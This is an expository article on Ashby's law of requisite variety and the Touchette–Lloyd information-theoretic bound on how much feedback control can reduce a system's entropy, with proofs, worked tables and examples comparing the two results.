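# The Touchette–Lloyd bound and Ashby's law of requisite variety

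## Ashby's law of requisite variety

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby argued that a regulator can keep outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses to the disturbances it meets. He called this the law of requisite variety. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in 2000 and 2004 that a controller that senses a system can lower the system's entropy, or uncertainty, by at most the largest reduction possible without sensing plus the amount of information it gains by sensing. Both results limit control by a quantity of information, and the entropy form of Ashby's law is a special case of the Touchette–Lloyd bound.

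Cybernetics is the study of regulation and control in machines and living things. Ashby, a psychiatrist, wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to teach the subject to biologists who knew only elementary algebra. An organism survives as long as certain essential variables, such as its blood volume, stay within limits despite outside disturbances. Ashby observed that a good regulator blocks the flow of information from those disturbances to the essential variables. For example, a person in a room with the blinds drawn and a perfect air-conditioner cannot tell from the room's temperature whether it is hot outside. Because regulation blocks information, Ashby could measure it with the tools of communication theory.

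### Variety, entropy and information

The variety of a set is the number of elements that an observer can tell apart, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 52, or about 5.7 bits. Logarithms are convenient because they let independent varieties be added instead of multiplied. Variety depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each with eight possible positions, has 64 combinations (6 bits), but an observer too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36 (about 5.2 bits).

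A count gives a rare possibility the same weight as a common one. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) supplied a measure that takes account of probabilities, the entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Ashby illustrated the relation between variety and entropy with a British traffic light, which shows red for 25 seconds, red and yellow together for 5, green for 25 and yellow for 5. The four states have a variety of 2 bits. A motorist who arrives at a random moment sees them with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.08, which give an entropy of 1.63 bits. Entropy equals variety measured in bits when all the states are equally likely, and is lower otherwise.

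Conditional entropy, H(X|C), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about X, I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C). Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and gets one digit in a hundred wrong. Before a digit arrives, the receiver's uncertainty about it is 1 bit. Afterwards, the receiver can assign a probability of 0.99 to one value and 0.01 to the other, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 0.919 bits per digit, or 919 bits a second. This is less than the 990 digits a second that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Counting correct digits would also give 500 bits a second for a receiver who ignored the line and tossed a coin, even though the coin provides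 no information about what was sent.

### The table and the counting argument

Ashby presented regulation as a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. The game uses a table in which each row is a possible disturbance and each column is a possible response. D picks a row, then R sees that choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, E. The table represents the part of the world that the regulator cannot change.

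Some tables make R's task trivial, because one response gives the same outcome against many disturbances. Ashby at first excluded these by requiring that no outcome appear twice in a column. If R sticks to one response, every change in the disturbance then changes the outcome. The table below reproduces the letters of his example, with nine disturbances and three responses. The last two columns add one good way for R to play.

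| Disturbance | α | β | γ | R's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ | k |
| 2 | k | e | f | α | k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β | k |
| 4 | b | b | b | α | b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α | c |
| 6 | h | h | m | α | h |
| 7 | j | d | d | α | j |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ | j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ | h |

Any single outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so R can use it to answer at most three disturbances. Nine disturbances therefore need at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. By the same argument, in any table with r rows, c columns and no repeats within a column, there are at least r/c different outcomes whatever R chooses. With two responses, R can at best halve the variety that the disturbances would otherwise produce, and with three, cut it to a third.

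In logarithmic form the division becomes a subtraction. Writing V_D, V_R and V_O for the varieties of disturbance, response and outcome in bits, Ashby stated the law in section 11/7 of the book as

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

For nine disturbances and three responses, this gives log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the disturbances stay the same, only giving R more responses can lower the floor, which Ashby summarized as "variety can destroy variety".

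He then relaxed the ban on repeats. Suppose that an outcome may appear up to k times in a column. One outcome can now answer up to k disturbances per response, hence kc disturbances in all, and the floor drops to r/(kc):

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R

Another of Ashby's tables shows why the correction is needed. It has five disturbances and four responses, and outcome a appears four times in the column for response γ. If R answers the first four disturbances with γ and the fifth with β, the outcome is always a. Two responses have then reduced five disturbances to one outcome, although the uncorrected law sets a minimum of 5/2. With k = 4 the minimum is 5/8, which is consistent with a single outcome. The term log k measures the protection that exists before the regulator varies its response. A tortoise's shell gives this kind of protection by turning many different blows and bites into the same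 negligible effect on the tissues inside.

### The entropy form

A count of disturbances does not reflect how often each one occurs. In section 11/8 Ashby proved a version of the law for probabilities, treating D, R and E as random variables. The ban on repeats becomes the condition H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that, given the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. A table without repeats satisfies this condition because each disturbance leads to a different outcome when the response is fixed, so the two uncertainties are equal.

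The proof takes three steps. The joint entropy of D and R can be split in two ways:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

By the condition, replacing H(D|R) with H(E|R) cannot make the right-hand side smaller:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R)

Knowing R cannot on average increase the uncertainty about E, so H(E|R) ≤ H(E). Substituting and rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The term H(R|D) is the randomness in the regulator's response to a known disturbance. When the disturbance fully determines the response, the term is zero and the formula reduces to

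H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

This shorter inequality also holds for a regulator that acts partly at random, since H(R|D) is never negative, but the lower bound it gives is then too low. Suppose there are four equally likely disturbances, so that H(D) = 2 bits, and a regulator that uses two responses equally often, so that H(R) = 1 bit. If the disturbance determines the response, the outcome must keep at least 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 bit of entropy. If the regulator chooses its response by tossing a coin, the lower bound is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits, so the outcome has at least as much entropy as the disturbance. The regulator lowers the bound below H(D) by H(R) − H(R|D), the mutual information between response and disturbance.

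The counting version follows from the entropy version. If all r disturbances are equally likely, then H(D) = log r. The entropy of c responses is at most log c, and the entropy of the outcomes is at most the logarithm of their number, so there are at least r/c outcomes.

To allow for repeated outcomes in a column, Ashby weakened the condition to H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, which lowers the bound on H(E) by K. For a table with at most k repeats in a column, K = log k is enough. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a later commentary, uses the full expression, H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K, to list ways to steady an outcome: more buffering (K), more variety of action (H(R)), or less uncertainty about which action suits a given disturbance (H(R|D)). Extra actions therefore help only if the regulator can choose well among them.

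The 1999 electronic edition of Ashby's book misprints some of these formulas. It has strict inequality signs where the argument requires ≥ and ≤. The last line of the entropy proof has H_D(E) where the preceding steps give H_D(R), Ashby's notation for H(R|D). The formula with k has log V_R, although V_R is already a logarithm.

### The regulator as a communication channel

A disturbance D affects the outcome directly through the table and indirectly through the regulator, whose response has to cancel the direct effect. The regulator can do this only to the extent that it responds differently to different disturbances. Ashby concluded in section 11/11 that a regulator can remove no more variety than it can transmit as a channel from D to the table.

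An exercise in the book gives a numerical example. A general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, for a total of ten million. Ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter, supply the general with only 576,000 bits a day, so complete regulation is impossible. Better intelligence alone would not make it possible, because the general can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Complete regulation requires enough channel capacity at every stage from sensing to action.

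Ashby connected this claim with Theorem 10 of Shannon's 1948 work. Shannon imagined an observer who sees both the message that entered a noisy line, X, and the message that came out, Y, and who sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel. If that channel has a capacity of H(X|Y), a suitable code can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. With less capacity, no code can. On the line that garbles one digit in a hundred, the observer has only to report where the errors fall, and this takes 81 bits a second. For the impossibility half, Shannon showed that a correction signal Z leaves an uncertainty of

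H(X|Y,Z) ≥ H(X|Y) − H(Z)

This inequality has the same form as H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). In both, the remaining uncertainty is at least the initial uncertainty minus the entropy of whatever does the correcting. Ashby matched Shannon's noise to the disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. In Ashby's case the message has zero entropy, because the regulator's task is to deliver a constant.

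Ashby's 1956 book already contains this comparison. He made it the subject of a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (reprinted in 1991), where he recalled that he had found the law first and noticed its relation to Shannon's theorem afterwards. Klaus Krippendorff's dictionary entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, calls the theorem an isomorph of the law. That is too strong, because Shannon also proved that a correction channel of the right capacity is enough, and Ashby's law has no counterpart to this half of the theorem. Shannon's proof relies on the freedom to choose a code for long stretches of message, but Ashby's regulator has to work with a given table.

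### A necessary condition

Requisite variety is thus necessary for regulation but not sufficient. In Ashby's nine-row table, R cannot reach the minimum of three outcomes, although it could in some other tables of the same size. No two of disturbances 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share an outcome, so R cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than five, which is the number in the play shown above. Ashby knew that the arrangement of the cells might prevent R from reaching the minimum, and he proved only that no arrangement lets R go below it.

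The law also does not specify which outcomes are good. An organism needs its essential variables to stay within an acceptable set, and a regulator could hold them constant at a fatal value. In the five-row table, R can force outcome a every time but can never produce outcome c, which does not appear in the table. If m outcomes are acceptable, the law implies that R needs at least r/(km) responses, but whether those responses lead to acceptable outcomes depends on the table.

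A controller does not, in general, need as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn point out in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* that the popular version of the law, which requires this, leaves out buffering. They cite a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The example is less clear than they suggest, because the bacterium chooses repeatedly, and ten successive choices between two actions allow 1,024 different sequences. Their correction is still right, and Ashby's five-row table shows this without the ambiguity.

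Ashby insisted that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a theorem about how letters can be arranged in a rectangular table, and no new device or material could overturn it. Applying the law does require observation, to determine what the disturbances are, how finely to distinguish the outcomes, and how often an outcome repeats within a column.

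## The Touchette–Lloyd inequality and what feedback can add

Ashby's regulator observes each disturbance before it responds. Many real controllers measure imperfectly, and some do not measure at all. Touchette and Lloyd asked how much more of a system's entropy a controller can remove if it first measures the system's state.

Touchette's MIT master's thesis, *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (2000), introduces the problem with a railway signalman. Trains arrive on one of two tracks and must leave on a single third track. If the junction connects only one incoming track at a time, a wrong setting causes a crash, so the signalman has to learn which track each train is on. This takes one bit per train when both tracks are equally likely, and would take three bits with eight equally likely tracks. If the two tracks merge instead, every train gets through and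 the signalman needs no information. The theorem limits what a controller can achieve by combining information about the state with actions that bring different states together.

In *Use of mutual information to decrease entropy* (1989), Lloyd, who later supervised the thesis, calculated how far Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that observes its surroundings, could lower their entropy without raising entropy elsewhere. The limit is the maximum entropy of the demon's memory minus the memory's initial entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), a short paper in *Physical Review Letters*, extended the idea to controllers in general. The thesis added a more informative proof, and Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), in *Physica A*, presented the full theory, with the inequality as Theorem 10.

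### Open-loop and closed-loop control

The model covers one step of control and has three random variables. X is the system's initial state, C is the controller's action, and X' is the final state. The system's dynamics set the probability p(x'|x,c) of each final state, given the initial state and the action. In closed-loop control the action depends on a measurement of the state, so the joint distribution is

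p(x,c,x') = p(x) p(c|x) p(x'|x,c)

In open-loop control the action is independent of the state:

p(x,c,x') = p(x) p(c) p(x'|x,c)

Open-loop and closed-loop control differ only in the middle factor. A thermostat is a closed-loop controller, while a toaster is an open-loop one because it runs the same way whether or not it holds bread. The mutual information I(X;C) is zero in open-loop control and positive in closed-loop control.

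Because C is the action, I(X;C) counts only information that affects what the controller does. If a sensor produces a reading S and the controller chooses its action from S alone, then I(X;C) is at most I(X;S). A controller that ignores its sensor is open-loop. Touchette gives an example of a closed-loop controller with no sensor, which calculates the current state from knowledge of past states.

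In this model, the measure of successful control is the reduction in the state's entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X'). A negative ΔH means control has made the state more uncertain. Touchette and Lloyd use H(X') instead of H(X'|C) because they want the final state to be predictable even to an observer who does not know which action the controller took. Observing a system can reduce the observer's uncertainty without stabilizing the system.

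### The open-loop baseline

An open-loop controller could always take the same action or choose one at random. Random choice never helps. By the definition of conditional entropy, H(X'|C) is the average of H(X'|c) over the actions, so

H(X') ≥ H(X'|C) ≥ min_c H(X'|c)

The action with the smallest H(X'|c) therefore does at least as well as any mixture. Suppose a bit equals 1 with probability 0.25, so its entropy is 0.81 bits, and the controller can either keep it or flip it. Either action leaves the entropy at 0.81 bits. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them raises it to 1 bit, because uncertainty about the action becomes uncertainty about the state. A mixture can match the best fixed action, for example when it combines two optimal actions that produce the same final distribution.

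The baseline is thus the largest reduction that any fixed action achieves on any initial distribution:

ΔH_open^max = max over p(x) and c of [H(X) − H(X'|c)]

For deterministic dynamics, the baseline is log₂ k bits, where k is the largest number of initial states that any available action sends to the same final state. Such an action removes only the uncertainty about which of those k states the system was in, which is at most log₂ k bits. It removes exactly this amount when the initial state is equally likely to be any of the k. The baseline is zero if every action only rearranges the states.

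### The inequality and its proof

The theorem states that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C)

Each bit of information in the controller's action can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the baseline.

The proof starts by considering only the occasions on which the controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions the initial state has the distribution p(x|c), which Bayes' rule gives as p(c|x)p(x)/p(c). An open-loop controller that always took action c, and started from this distribution, would produce the same final states. The baseline covers every initial distribution, including this one, so

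H(X|c) − H(X'|c) ≤ ΔH_open^max

This holds for every action that the controller uses. Averaging over the actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives

H(X|C) − H(X'|C) ≤ ΔH_open^max

Finally, H(X') ≥ H(X'|C), since knowing the action cannot on average increase the uncertainty about the final state. Hence

H(X) − H(X') ≤ H(X) − H(X'|C) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open^max

and H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C).

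The short paper of 2000 instead added auxiliary variables to the system and controller so that the combined system conserved entropy, then separated out the mutual information. This argument assumes without proof that the remaining terms can be no larger with feedback than without it. The later proof fills this gap by treating a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, each with its own initial distribution.

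The later proof also shows when a controller reaches the bound. Writing H(X) as H(X|C) + I(X;C), and H(X') in the same way, gives an exact equation:

ΔH = I(X;C) − I(X';C) + [H(X|C) − H(X'|C)]

The bracket is the actions' average entropy reduction on the distributions p(x|c), and it cannot exceed the baseline. I(X';C) is the information that the action still carries about the final state. A controller reaches the bound only if I(X';C) is zero and every action it uses achieves the full baseline on its own p(x|c). By Theorem 11 of the 2004 paper, if all the actions remove the same amount of entropy, with or without feedback, the controller is optimal exactly when I(X';C) = 0. A similar subtraction appears in physics, where Sagawa and Ueda's *Role of Mutual Information in Entropy Production under Information Exchanges* (2013) limits the entropy decrease from feedback to the initial mutual information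 between system and memory minus what remains at the end.

### Keeping or flipping one bit

Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a controlled-NOT gate, which keeps a bit if C = 0 and flips it if C = 1. The signalman's junction works the same way, with "on track" and "crashed" as the final states. Both actions only rearrange the two states, so the baseline is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller sets C = X, so the bit always ends as 0. This uses H(X) bits of information to remove H(X) bits of entropy.

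Now suppose the sensor reads the bit wrongly with probability e. The final state is 1 exactly when the sensor makes an error, so H(X') is the entropy of an event with probability e, whatever the initial distribution. For e = 0.1 this is 0.469 bits. If the bit is initially fair, control removes 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of entropy. The sensor also provides 0.531 bits of information about the initial state, so the controller reaches the bound.

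A biased bit gives a different result. The table shows three cases, with all quantities in bits.

| P(X=1) | Sensor error | I(X;C) | I(X';C) | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.18 | −0.16 |

In the second case the sensor supplies 0.41 bits but control removes only 0.34. Because the bit is usually 0, a reading of 1 is less reliable: the sensor reads 1 with probability 0.3, and 25% of those readings are errors, compared with about 3.6% of its readings of 0. The final state is 1 whenever the sensor has made an error, so knowing the action still helps predict the final state. This remaining information, I(X';C), is 0.07 bits, which accounts for the entire shortfall. For a fair bit, the chance of error is 10% after either reading, so the action doesn't help predict the final state. In his thesis, Touchette gave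 a nonzero I(X';C) for the fair bit and could not explain why that controller was optimal. Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper corrects the value to zero.

In the third case, control raises the entropy from 0.81 to 0.97 bits. The sensor is wrong 40% of the time, and even when it reads 1, the bit is still more likely to be 0. The controller flips the bit anyway. It would do better to ignore the sensor and never flip the bit.

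Noise in the action causes another kind of loss. Suppose again that the system is a fair bit and the sensor error is 0.1, but that the gate also has a 0.1 probability of doing the opposite of what the controller selects. The final state is now 1 when exactly one of the two errors occurs, which has probability 0.18, so control removes only 0.32 of the 0.53 bits sensed. Here I(X';C) is zero, and all of the loss comes from the noise that the gate adds. The thesis proposes a formula for such cases, ΔH = [1 − H(d)] I(X;C), where H(d) is the entropy of an action error with probability d. Touchette inferred it from calculations and had no proof. The formula is incorrect, since it gives 0.28 bits in this example instead of 0.32.

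A better rule can sometimes recover the loss. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that tries to move a quantity X to zero by subtracting a noisy measurement of it. X and the measurement noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If they have equal variance, the measurement carries 0.5 bits of information about X. Subtracting the whole measurement cancels X but leaves the noise in its place, so the entropy does not fall. Subtracting half the measurement halves the variance, which removes 0.5 bits of entropy and reaches the bound. In general, the controller reaches the bound by subtracting a fraction P/(P + N) of the measurement, where P is the variance of X and N is the variance of the noise. The remainder is independent of the measurement, so I(X';C) = 0.

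### Why the baseline covers all initial distributions

It seems natural to compare open-loop and closed-loop controllers that start from the same distribution. With the baseline defined in this way, however, the inequality is false. Consider a system with four equally likely states and two actions:

| Initial state | Final state under action 0 | Final state under action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
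| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The initial entropy is 2 bits. Without sensing, either action leaves the system in state 0 half the time and in states 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. This distribution has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so open-loop control removes 0.5 bits. With a one-bit sensor that distinguishes states 0 and 1 from states 2 and 3, the controller can take action 0 for the first pair and action 1 for the second. The system then always ends in state 0, so control removes all 2 bits. If the bound used 0.5 bits as its open-loop baseline, it would allow a reduction of only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits.

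Besides supplying one bit, the sensor here lets the controller apply each action only to the pair of states that the action merges. The action removes 1 bit when applied to a pair of equally likely states, but only 0.5 bits when applied to all four. No action merges more than two states, so the correct baseline is 1 bit. The bound is then 1 + 1 = 2 bits, which the controller reaches.

The difference can be larger when wrong actions add noise. A blog post on the theorem, *Proof Explained*, describes a system whose states are the 32 strings of five bits. If the action matches the current string, the system moves to 00000. Otherwise, it moves at random to one of the 31 strings other than 00000. Suppose the initial state is one of two equally likely strings. A controller that can tell them apart uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. Without that information, a controller guesses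 wrongly half the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.48. A same-start baseline would therefore be −2.48 bits. Adding the 1 bit of information would give a limit of −1.48 bits for feedback, but feedback achieves +1. The correct baseline is 0, which a controller without a sensor reaches when the system starts from a single known string.

Touchette's thesis contains an apparent counterexample of the same kind, a particle in a box with N equally likely positions. A sensor reports which half of the box the particle is in, and the controller can push a piston into either half. If the particle is in the chosen half, the piston compresses it into the position at that end of the box; otherwise, the particle spreads evenly over all N positions. For N = 8, the initial entropy is 3 bits. Pushing the piston without using the sensor removes about 0.78 bits. Using the sensor to choose the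 correct half removes 2 bits, because the particle ends up at one end or the other with equal probability, which leaves 1 bit. The 2 bits removed exceed the sum of 0.78 bits and the 1 bit of information from the sensor, and the same holds for every even N above 6.

Touchette resolves the contradiction by calculating the baseline from the distributions that occur in the problem, which are p(x) and the distributions p(x|c) after each measurement. A particle equally likely to be anywhere in the correct half has an entropy of log₂(N/2), and the piston removes all of it. For N = 8, the baseline is therefore 2 bits and the bound is 3 bits. Control removes only 2 bits because the end where the particle finishes depends on the action, so I(X';C) is 1 bit. Restricting the baseline this way is valid because the proof applies it only to the distributions p(x|c). For a known sensor and starting distribution,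 this baseline can give a tighter bound than a maximum over all distributions.

The short paper of 2000 defined the baseline only as the maximum decrease in entropy obtainable by open-loop control, without mentioning the initial distribution. Some later statements of the theorem use the version that fails. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) states that feedback can bring the final entropy at most I(X;C) below the lowest value that open-loop control can reach. In the four-state system, feedback brings it 1.5 bits below that value, while I(X;C) is 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd's measure of efficiency has the same weakness. They divide the difference between the final entropies without and with feedback by I(X;C), and treat 1 as the maximum. If both controllers start from the same distribution, the four-state controller has an efficiency of 1.5.

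### Information permits improvement but does not guarantee it

A controller that can measure the state can always ignore the measurement and take the best fixed action. The best closed-loop controller therefore does at least as well as the best open-loop controller from the same starting point. A particular closed-loop controller may do worse, as the one with the 40% sensor error does. In some systems, measurement cannot improve the result. For example, if every action sends every state to 00000, a controller without a sensor already removes all the entropy.

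Even with useful information, a controller may remove much less entropy than the bound allows. *Proof Explained* gives an example with five-bit strings, where each string has a matching action that changes it to 00000 and every other action leaves it unchanged. The baseline is 1 bit, because an action can merge its target string with 00000. The controller sees the first four bits and always guesses that the last is 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely, its action carries 4 bits of information about the state, so the bound is 5 bits. The final entropy is 2.83 bits, so control removes only 2.17 bits. About 1.89 bits of the shortfall are information that the action still carries about the final state, since a failed guess leaves a string whose first four bits match the action. The other 0.94 bits arise because the controller cannot tell apart the two strings that share their first four bits,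 and its actions on these pairs remove far less than the baseline on average. For most pairs, the action changes one string to 00000 and leaves the other unchanged, so two equally likely possibilities remain.

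## What the inequality keeps, sharpens and leaves out of Ashby's law

Ashby's disturbance D corresponds to Touchette and Lloyd's initial state X, his response R to their action C, and his outcome E to their final state X'. Ashby's table is the special case of the rule p(x'|x,c) in which the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Touchette and Lloyd took X and X' to be states of the same system, whereas Ashby's disturbance and outcome can be different kinds of thing, such as a gust of wind and a ship's heading. Their proof compares only entropies, so it holds in both cases.

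In Ashby's notation, the Touchette–Lloyd bound is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − ΔH_open^max

Ashby's 1956 formula was H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). Since I(D;R) = H(R) − H(R|D), it can be rewritten as

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

This is the Touchette–Lloyd bound with a baseline of zero. The baseline is zero because Ashby bans repeated outcomes, so a fixed response leaves the entropy unchanged.

If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, a fixed response can merge up to k disturbances, so the baseline is exactly log k. Therefore

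H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − log k ≥ H(D) − H(R) − log k

The first inequality is the Touchette–Lloyd bound. The second holds because a response cannot carry more information than its own entropy. The two limits differ by H(R|D), the randomness in the response to a known disturbance.

The proofs also share their main step. Ashby assumed that H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K for some number K. Touchette and Lloyd proved that this inequality holds for every controller if K is the baseline. No smaller K works for every controller, because a controller that always takes the best single action removes exactly the baseline from the most favorable initial distribution.

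For a particular regulator, Ashby's condition can give a tighter limit than the Touchette–Lloyd bound. Suppose response α turns four equally likely disturbances into outcomes a, a, b and c, and response β turns them into b, c, d and e. A regulator that uses β against the first two disturbances and α against the last two never produces the repeated outcome a. Ashby's condition therefore holds with K = 0, and the minimum outcome entropy is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which the regulator reaches. The general baseline is also 1 bit, because α can merge the first two disturbances, so the Touchette–Lloyd minimum is 0.

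### Variety without information

For Ashby's nine-row table, the information terms give a higher minimum for the outcome's entropy than counting responses does. If the nine disturbances are equally likely, H(D) is 3.17 bits. The play shown earlier uses α five times, γ three times and β once, so H(R) is 1.35 bits. The disturbance determines the response, so I(D;R) is also 1.35 bits, and the outcome's entropy must be at least 1.82 bits. Counting three responses gives a minimum of 1.58 bits. The actual entropy is 2.20 bits, which is 0.38 bits above the 1.82-bit minimum. This difference is the information that the response carries about the outcome. For example, outcome b occurs only when the regulator plays α.

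The difference between variety and information is larger when the controller cannot observe the state. Let X be equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7, and let X' = X − C, counting modulo 8 so that −1 becomes 7. Each of the eight actions only rearranges the states, so the baseline is zero. The table compares six controllers, with all quantities in bits.

| Controller | H(C) | I(X;C) | H(X) − H(C) | H(X) − I(X;C) | Actual H(X') |
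|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Subtracts a random number from 0 to 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Senses whether X is at least 4; subtracts 4 if so, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Does the same, then subtracts a random number from 0 to 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.66 |
| Senses X fully and subtracts it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Senses X fully but adds it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

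Counting responses gives a minimum of log 8 − log 8 = 0 for all six controllers, because each has eight actions available. Using H(C) instead gives the right minimum for the controller that never varies its action, but still gives 0 for the one that acts at random. Only the mutual information shows that acting at random achieves nothing and that a controller with a one-bit sensor leaves at least 2 bits, however many actions it uses. The last row shows that even full information does not guarantee success.

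Ashby's law holds for the random controller, because his full entropy formula, which includes H(R|D), gives the correct minimum of 3 bits. The law seems to fail when the short form, V_D − V_R, is applied to a regulator that cannot observe the disturbance. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* makes the same point, that a blindly chosen action is less likely to be adequate as the variety of disturbances grows. Here, a random action brings the system to 0 one time in eight.

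### Noise, baselines and acceptable outcomes

Each cell in Ashby's table holds one outcome, but Touchette and Lloyd also allow random outcomes. Suppose each cell holds two outcomes, a coin toss selects one of them, and no outcome appears twice in a column. With a fixed response, the outcome has one bit more entropy than the disturbance. The baseline is therefore −1 bit, and even a regulator that observes the disturbance exactly leaves at least 1 bit of entropy in the outcome. Ashby's formula with K = 0 remains true but gives a minimum of 0. Touchette and Lloyd represent noise as an extra random variable that selects among deterministic rules. In Ashby's terms, the coin is a second disturbance that the regulator cannot observe.

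The baseline also separates what sensing contributes from what the system does without it. Ashby treated a regulator that always gives the same response as one that does nothing, and he assumed a fixed number of repeats to keep the calculation manageable. Touchette and Lloyd defined the comparison for any dynamics. In Ashby's five-row table, with equally likely disturbances, always playing γ lowers the entropy from 2.32 bits to 0.72, so sensing is needed only to remove the remaining 0.72 bits.

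A baseline makes the result less sensitive to how an observer lists the disturbances. According to a footnote in *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), Ashby's law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and this is the key assumption in real applications. Suppose an observer of the eight-state system splits every state into two equally likely versions that behave identically. H(D) rises from 3 bits to 4, but the baseline also rises, from 0 bits to 1, because each action now merges pairs of states. The minimum for H(E) therefore stays the same, although the rise in H(D) alone would seem to call for more control. Ashby's correction for repeats has the same effect.

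The later model leaves out Ashby's set of acceptable outcomes. Neither inequality contains this set, but Ashby defined successful regulation by it, while Touchette and Lloyd measured success by entropy alone. If m outcomes are acceptable, staying among them requires H(E) ≤ log m, and therefore

I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − log k − log m

Keeping the eight-state system at 0 or 1 thus takes at least 2 bits of information. Having 2 bits does not guarantee this result, because a controller could use them to hold the system at 4 or 5 instead. In *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) criticize entropy as a goal because it does not distinguish one exactly known state from another. They recommend a cost function suited to the task. Touchette and Lloyd also accepted that other applications might need other measures.

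Low entropy can be the wrong goal even for a perfect controller. Ashby gives the example of a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The beam's direction varies widely, but its angle relative to the aircraft stays at zero. To apply either inequality here, one has to choose that relative angle as the outcome. More broadly, Ashby concluded that if a regulator can produce any chosen outcome despite the disturbances, whoever sets the target has complete control. The outcome then varies as much as the commands do.

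### Three meanings of feedback

The regulator in Ashby's chapter on requisite variety senses the disturbance directly, as a heating system does when it uses an outdoor thermometer to turn up the heat before the room cools. Engineers usually call this feedforward. Such a regulator can in principle be perfect, because it does not have to get information about the disturbance from its effect on the outcome.

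Touchette and Lloyd's controller senses the state of the system. In a single step, the controller has to cancel the uncertainty in the initial state, so the initial state plays the same role as Ashby's disturbance, and perfect control is again possible. Over many steps, the controller measures the state that resulted from the previous step, and disturbances that arrive after the measurement act as noise.

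A third kind of regulator gets information about a disturbance only from the error that the disturbance has already caused. An ordinary thermostat, for example, responds after the room has cooled. Ashby devoted his next chapter to such error-controlled regulators and argued that they cannot be perfect, because all their information about the disturbance comes through the outcome, and a perfectly regulated outcome would be constant and carry no information. The better the regulator works, the more it blocks the information it depends on. Partial regulation is still possible, and often useful, because a small error can indicate that a larger one is coming.

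To illustrate the argument with the eight-state system, suppose that a disturbance from 0 to 7 arrives at each step, and that the error is the disturbance minus the response, modulo 8. The regulator sees only past errors, but it can add each error to its own response to work out the disturbance. If successive disturbances are independent and all eight values are equally likely, knowing past disturbances doesn't help the regulator predict the next one, so the error still has all 3 bits of entropy.

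Now suppose that the disturbance stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes to one of the other seven values at random. Knowing the last disturbance leaves 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the next, so the past provides at most 2.25 bits of information about it. A regulator that subtracts the last disturbance reaches this limit, leaving an error with 0.75 bits of entropy. The error is nonzero only when the disturbance changes, one time in ten, and the regulator can then work out the new value from it. A regulator that senses each disturbance directly could leave no error.

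The systems engineer Roger Conant reached the general form of this conclusion in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969). He found that error-controlled regulators are essentially coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of disturbances. Cause-controlled regulators, which respond to the disturbance itself, avoid some of the limitations of error control but need enough channel capacity. Principia Cybernetica Web applies the law of requisite variety to both feedforward and feedback. This is correct for the number of responses needed, but that number does not show that a regulator working only from errors must make some errors.

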